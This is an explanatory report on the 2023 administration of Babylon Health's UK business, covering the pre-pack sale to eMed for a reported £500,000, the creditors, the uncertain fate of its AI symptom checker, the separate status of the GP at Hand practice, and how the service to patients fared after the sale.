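When the MindMaze deal failed on 7 August, Babylon had less than three weeks to sell its UK business. A letter to prospective buyers described an "accelerated bidding process" run by the restructuring firm Alvarez & Marsal. Bids were due by noon on Monday 21 August, and Babylon wanted a binding agreement by Friday 25 August, according to Sifted's *Babylon hopes to secure a buyer by Friday* (2023). Fewer than ten parties were interested. Industry observers suggested the insurers Bupa and Vitality, the technology companies HealthHero and Cera, and Parsa as possible buyers. The Swedish company Kry said it had not made an offer.

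Babylon was in a hurry to sell partly because its customers might leave. Centene had just left the US business. Adam Kudryl, a corporate lawyer at Harper James, told Sifted that Bupa and the NHS would probably have the right to end their contracts if Babylon could not fulfil them, and that losing the contracts would reduce the price further. The letter to buyers said that UK customers such as the NHS and Bupa would have a say in the deal.

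The Friday deadline passed without an announcement. On Wednesday 30 August, Bloomberg reported that Babylon had filed a notice of intention to appoint administrators at the High Court. Such a notice temporarily prevents creditors from enforcing their debts while a company prepares for administration. The protection lasts ten days, according to PYMNTS's *Babylon Holdings’ Financial Difficulties Mount After Merger Failure*, which relayed the Bloomberg story. The administrators took office and announced a sale on the same day as Bloomberg's report.

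### Which companies entered administration

Andrea Jakes and Mark Firmin of Alvarez & Marsal became joint administrators of Babylon Group Holdings on 30 August, according to The Gazette's official notice, *Appointment of Administrators* (2023). They also took control of its subsidiary Babylon Partners. That evening they announced that they had sold "certain of the companies' UK businesses and assets" to eMed Healthcare UK Limited, as HTN's *Digital-first care company Babylon puts two divisions into administration* reported.

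A "pre-pack" is a sale that a company arranges before entering administration and completes immediately afterwards. It spares customers and staff a period of uncertainty about the insolvent company's future, but ordinary creditors usually learn of the sale only once it is done and have to trust that the sellers looked hard enough for a better offer. Babylon's bidders had two weeks between the public announcement of 7 August and the deadline. A longer search might have raised the price, but Babylon had no committed funding to keep the business running in the meantime.

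Under the May plan, the parent was to enter administration and Babylon Group Holdings was not. The August sale reversed this. As planned, though, Babylon Healthcare Services, which provided clinical care, stayed out of insolvency. The administrators told Pulse that the clinical business had been sold "solvently" (*GP at Hand ‘not impacted’ by Babylon UK insolvency*).

### What eMed bought and what it paid

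eMed is a US digital health company that was then known mainly for home testing kits. It created eMed Healthcare UK to make the purchase. In its announcement of 19 October, eMed (2023) said the new subsidiary had acquired Babylon Healthcare Services and "certain assets" of Babylon Group Holdings and Babylon Partners.

These purchases had different legal effects. Babylon Healthcare Services changed owner but remained the same company, so it could keep its staff, contracts and registrations, along with any debts. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health services in England, lists the provider under its old name and adds "also known as eMed" (*Babylon Healthcare Services Limited*). eMed could choose the assets it wanted from the two companies in administration and leave the debts behind.

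The UK business employed about 1,100 people, including 700 clinicians, and delivered more than 1.2 million appointments in the year to August 2023. *Babylon bought by EMed Healthcare* (Simons, 2023) reports that Babylon provided the remote GP service for most of Bupa's retail customers. Its contract with Bupa was due to run until 2025. eMed said it would continue the service for both NHS and private patients.

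Neither side initially disclosed the price, according to pharmaphorum's *Two Babylon Health divisions have been sold to eMed*. Three weeks later, HLTH's *Bankrupt digital health company Babylon sells U.K. assets for just $620,000* (2023) put it at £500,000, summarising a news story that drew on an insolvency filing. The Week's *Babylon Health* gives the same figure, which was less than £500 for each employee. The full cost to eMed went beyond the price, because it also took on a business that had relied on its parent for money. Accounts filed in 2022 described Babylon Healthcare Services as "reliant on financial support" from the parent, according to Pulse's *Babylon is ‘fully committed’ to London NHS GP offering despite financial woes*.

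According to HLTH, the filing said that attempts to sell the whole business had failed because of its debts and lack of cash. Even if AlbaCore had received the entire sale price, it would have recovered less than 0.2% of its $380.5 million in loans.

AlbaCore probably had the first claim on most of the money. The Insolvency Practitioners Association's *IPA exclusive industry update from Insolvency Insider* reports that Kroll Trustee Services had several charges registered against Babylon Partners. Kroll was probably acting for AlbaCore's funds. English law reserves a share of some secured assets for unsecured creditors, but on £500,000 that share would be only about £100,000 before the costs of the administration. Neither HLTH nor The Week reports what any creditor received. The administrators may have raised more money by selling assets that eMed did not take.

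### The AI tools

According to Nicol-Schwarz (2023), in *Babylon finds buyer for its UK business*, Babylon Partners held the company's AI technology, including the symptom checker and the triage tools, which sort patients by urgency. Babylon had also been trying to sell this technology in August.

Accounts conflict on whether eMed bought Babylon's AI. pharmaphorum reported that eMed had bought two of Babylon's divisions, apparently meaning Babylon Group Holdings and Babylon Partners, which would have included the AI. Nicol-Schwarz described only the clinical services arm as sold, and wrote that the administrators would look to sell what remained. eMed itself said it had bought some of Babylon Partners' assets, but did not list them.

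Those assets probably included the patient app, or at least the right to use it, since the app stayed in service and soon carried eMed's logo. It is less clear whether they included the symptom checker. eMed's October announcement promotes round-the-clock appointments, care for long-term conditions and a weight-loss programme, but does not mention the symptom checker or AI. In November 2026 the GP at Hand home page offered video and telephone appointments, again without mentioning a symptom checker. eMed evidently did not see the AI as a selling point, but these omissions do not establish whether it owns the software, someone else bought it, or it fell out of use.

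NHS patients did not need the symptom checker to see a doctor. CQC's *GP at hand* (2019), an inspection report, described the checker as an optional source of health information that did not triage patients. GP at Hand could therefore offer the same appointments without it.

### Why GP at Hand was not part of the sale

Several publications wrongly reported that eMed had bought GP at Hand. The Insolvency Practitioners Association's trade update said it was part of the clinical business that eMed acquired. The Independent's *Firm behind NHS GP at Hand service places two divisions into administration* listed the "GP at Hand app" among the assets sold. Sifted made the same mistake but corrected it. Powell later repeated the error in an LSE article about his research, saying that "GP at Hand was sold".

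The administrators told Pulse that they could not have included GP at Hand in the deal because it was a "completely separate" partnership that did not belong to the Babylon group. GP at Hand had not entered any insolvency process and still had a contract with Babylon Healthcare Services.

Earlier official documents support them. According to CQC, the practice treated patients under its own general medical services (GMS) contract, the standard agreement between a GP practice and NHS England. It had four partners, three of them GPs, and subcontracted the digital service to a Babylon company. NHS England's fact sheet *GP at Hand* also describes it as an NHS practice working within a GMS contract. The confusion is understandable, since the practice had used Babylon's name and patients reached it through Babylon's app. The Independent may have been right about the app, which did belong to Babylon.

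GP at Hand's partners were responsible for its patients, but the practice depended heavily on Babylon. At the time of the 2019 inspection, it directly employed five GPs, while about 140 worked for it through the Babylon subcontract. Babylon also supplied the practice's senior management and governance teams.

If Babylon Healthcare Services had closed, the practice would have kept its NHS contract but lost most of its doctors, unless its staffing had changed a great deal since 2019. Darren Tymens, a GP commenting on Pulse's article, worried that the partners might face unlimited liabilities and that 100,000 patients could suddenly move to other practices. eMed's purchase removed the immediate danger, but the practice still relied on one large supplier.

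### What the NHS and patients were told

The day after the merger failed, Pulse reported Babylon's assurance that there would be "no impact" on its services to GP at Hand. This proved broadly correct, but Babylon could not guarantee it, since it had warned in the same statement that parts of the group might enter administration.

In April 2023 NHS North West London, the local NHS body that manages the practice's contract, declined to tell Pulse whether it had a plan in case Babylon wound down its services. After the sale it said it was "actively monitoring" the situation and was in regular contact with the practice "so we can be forewarned if anything changes". It did not expect any effect on patients, but it had received no updates from the practice about a sale process. It may have had a private contingency plan, perhaps to avoid alarming patients, but its public statements describe only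 monitoring, which would not have provided appointments if the supplier had failed.

Patients heard about the new owner that autumn in an email from Matt Noble, one of the practice's GP partners. According to Pulse's *Former Babylon NHS arm changes its name to eMed GP at Hand*, he told them that Babylon would rebrand as eMed over the next few weeks and that they would continue to receive "the high levels of care" they expected. He also promised a "fresh new look" for the five clinics, with new features and facilities. eMed told Pulse it had no other plans to change the clinics. NHS North West London said it was "assured that service provision remains the same for all patients registered".

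### What changed for patients

The basic service appears to have continued much as before:

| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics | Fulham, Canary Wharf, Wimbledon, Victoria and Euston (April 2023) | The same five (November 2026) |
| Online appointments | 24 hours a day (2019) | 24 hours a day (November 2026) |
| Reported patient list | 43,000 (2019); about 100,000 (August 2023) | About 100,000 (autumn 2023) |
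| CQC rating | Good (inspected January 2019) | No later inspection listed |

The main restriction affected people who wanted to join the practice. Until early 2023 it had accepted patients from a wide area of London, but by March it had suspended registration for anyone living outside central Fulham. The restriction was still on its website in August. Tim Rideout, eMed's president of global clinical services, told Jenkins in a Pulse interview that the practice had "kept it tight" during the acquisition to make sure its corporate foundations were solid. The acquisition may explain why the restriction stayed in place, but the restriction began five months before the sale, when Babylon was already short of money.

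It is unclear exactly when the practice lifted the limit. Pulse reported during the rebrand that anyone who lived or worked within 40 minutes of a clinic could join. Rideout gave the same rule in his interview and also said the practice would probably open its list wider "very shortly". By November 2026 the practice was inviting people to register online.

The reported list sizes are too rough to show whether existing patients left. Parsa gave a figure of about 115,000 in October 2022, while press reports in 2023 used a round 100,000, which the practice had passed at least a year earlier. NHS England publishes exact counts, but a fall in them would be hard to interpret because the practice had been turning away new patients for months and working-age Londoners move often. The NHS also removes people from GP lists if they do not answer letters checking their details, and GP at Hand warns its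 patients about this.

Patient surveys also provide limited evidence of how the sale affected patients. The 2023 GP Patient Survey took place before the sale, and NHS England redesigned the survey in 2024, so results from before and after the sale are not directly comparable. Babylon said in April 2023 that more than 72% of GP at Hand patients could see a clinician within 24 hours of booking and that over 90% were satisfied, but these were the company's own figures, published while it was defending its finances. Even a reliable change in satisfaction could not be attributed to the new owner alone, because other GP practices also changed how they offered appointments over those years.

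The CQC rating is not evidence for or against the sale, because it dates from an inspection in January 2019, before the sale took place. The practice then had fewer than half as many patients. Inspectors rated it good overall but said it needed to improve the effectiveness of its care, partly because too few children had received their vaccinations and too few women had attended cervical screening. They also found that some patients waited too long for referrals and test results. The rating doesn't show whether the practice has since fixed these problems, which matters more to patients than its supplier's new name.

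### eMed's business since the sale

eMed had good reason to keep GP at Hand if the contract covered its costs. It had not always done so: Babylon's accounts had shown the NHS work relying on profits from private care. Rideout told Jenkins that the practice had become financially sustainable even before eMed bought the supplier. He attributed this to a wider mix of staff. Patients with back pain, for example, went straight to a physiotherapist and did not see a doctor first. This is a plausible way to save money, since GPs are expensive, but Rideout had worked for Babylon and was now speaking for its buyer. In April 2023 Babylon had claimed only that its UK businesses had a profitable margin on the cost of delivering care, which may leave out overheads such as technology and management.

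The arrangement was still in place in July 2026, when GP at Hand said on its *Our Partnerships* page that Babylon Healthcare Services, trading as eMed, provided "some" of its digital and in-person appointments as a subcontractor. The practice also described staff employed through a primary care network, a group of practices that share services. It may have depended less on its supplier than in 2019, but "some" could mean a small share of appointments or nearly all of them. By November the practice had dropped the eMed name from its home page and called itself simply GP at Hand.

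eMed's own plans centred on weight loss. Its October 2023 announcement introduced a programme with weekly check-ins, run by clinicians, that included the use of Wegovy, a brand of the appetite-reducing drug semaglutide. Patients on such a programme pay privately for continuing treatment, whereas a GP practice receives a largely fixed NHS payment for each patient however often they call. eMed reportedly raised $200 million in March 2026, though money for a US group need not reach its UK clinics.

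eMed Healthcare UK registered a pharmacy in London in October 2024, which dispensed private prescriptions for weight-management medicines to a small number of people. On 2 December 2025 an inspector found that it met 24 of 26 standards, according to the General Pharmaceutical Council's *Registered pharmacy inspection report*. Some dispensing labels lacked legally required information, so the pharmacy might have been supplying medicines unlawfully. Its website was also inaccurate or misleading, because it sent people to two other sites, SheMed and HeMed, for its privacy and complaints policies and mixed up the names of the pharmacy and its owner. The regulator required an improvement plan. The inspection did not cover GP at Hand or its NHS prescriptions.
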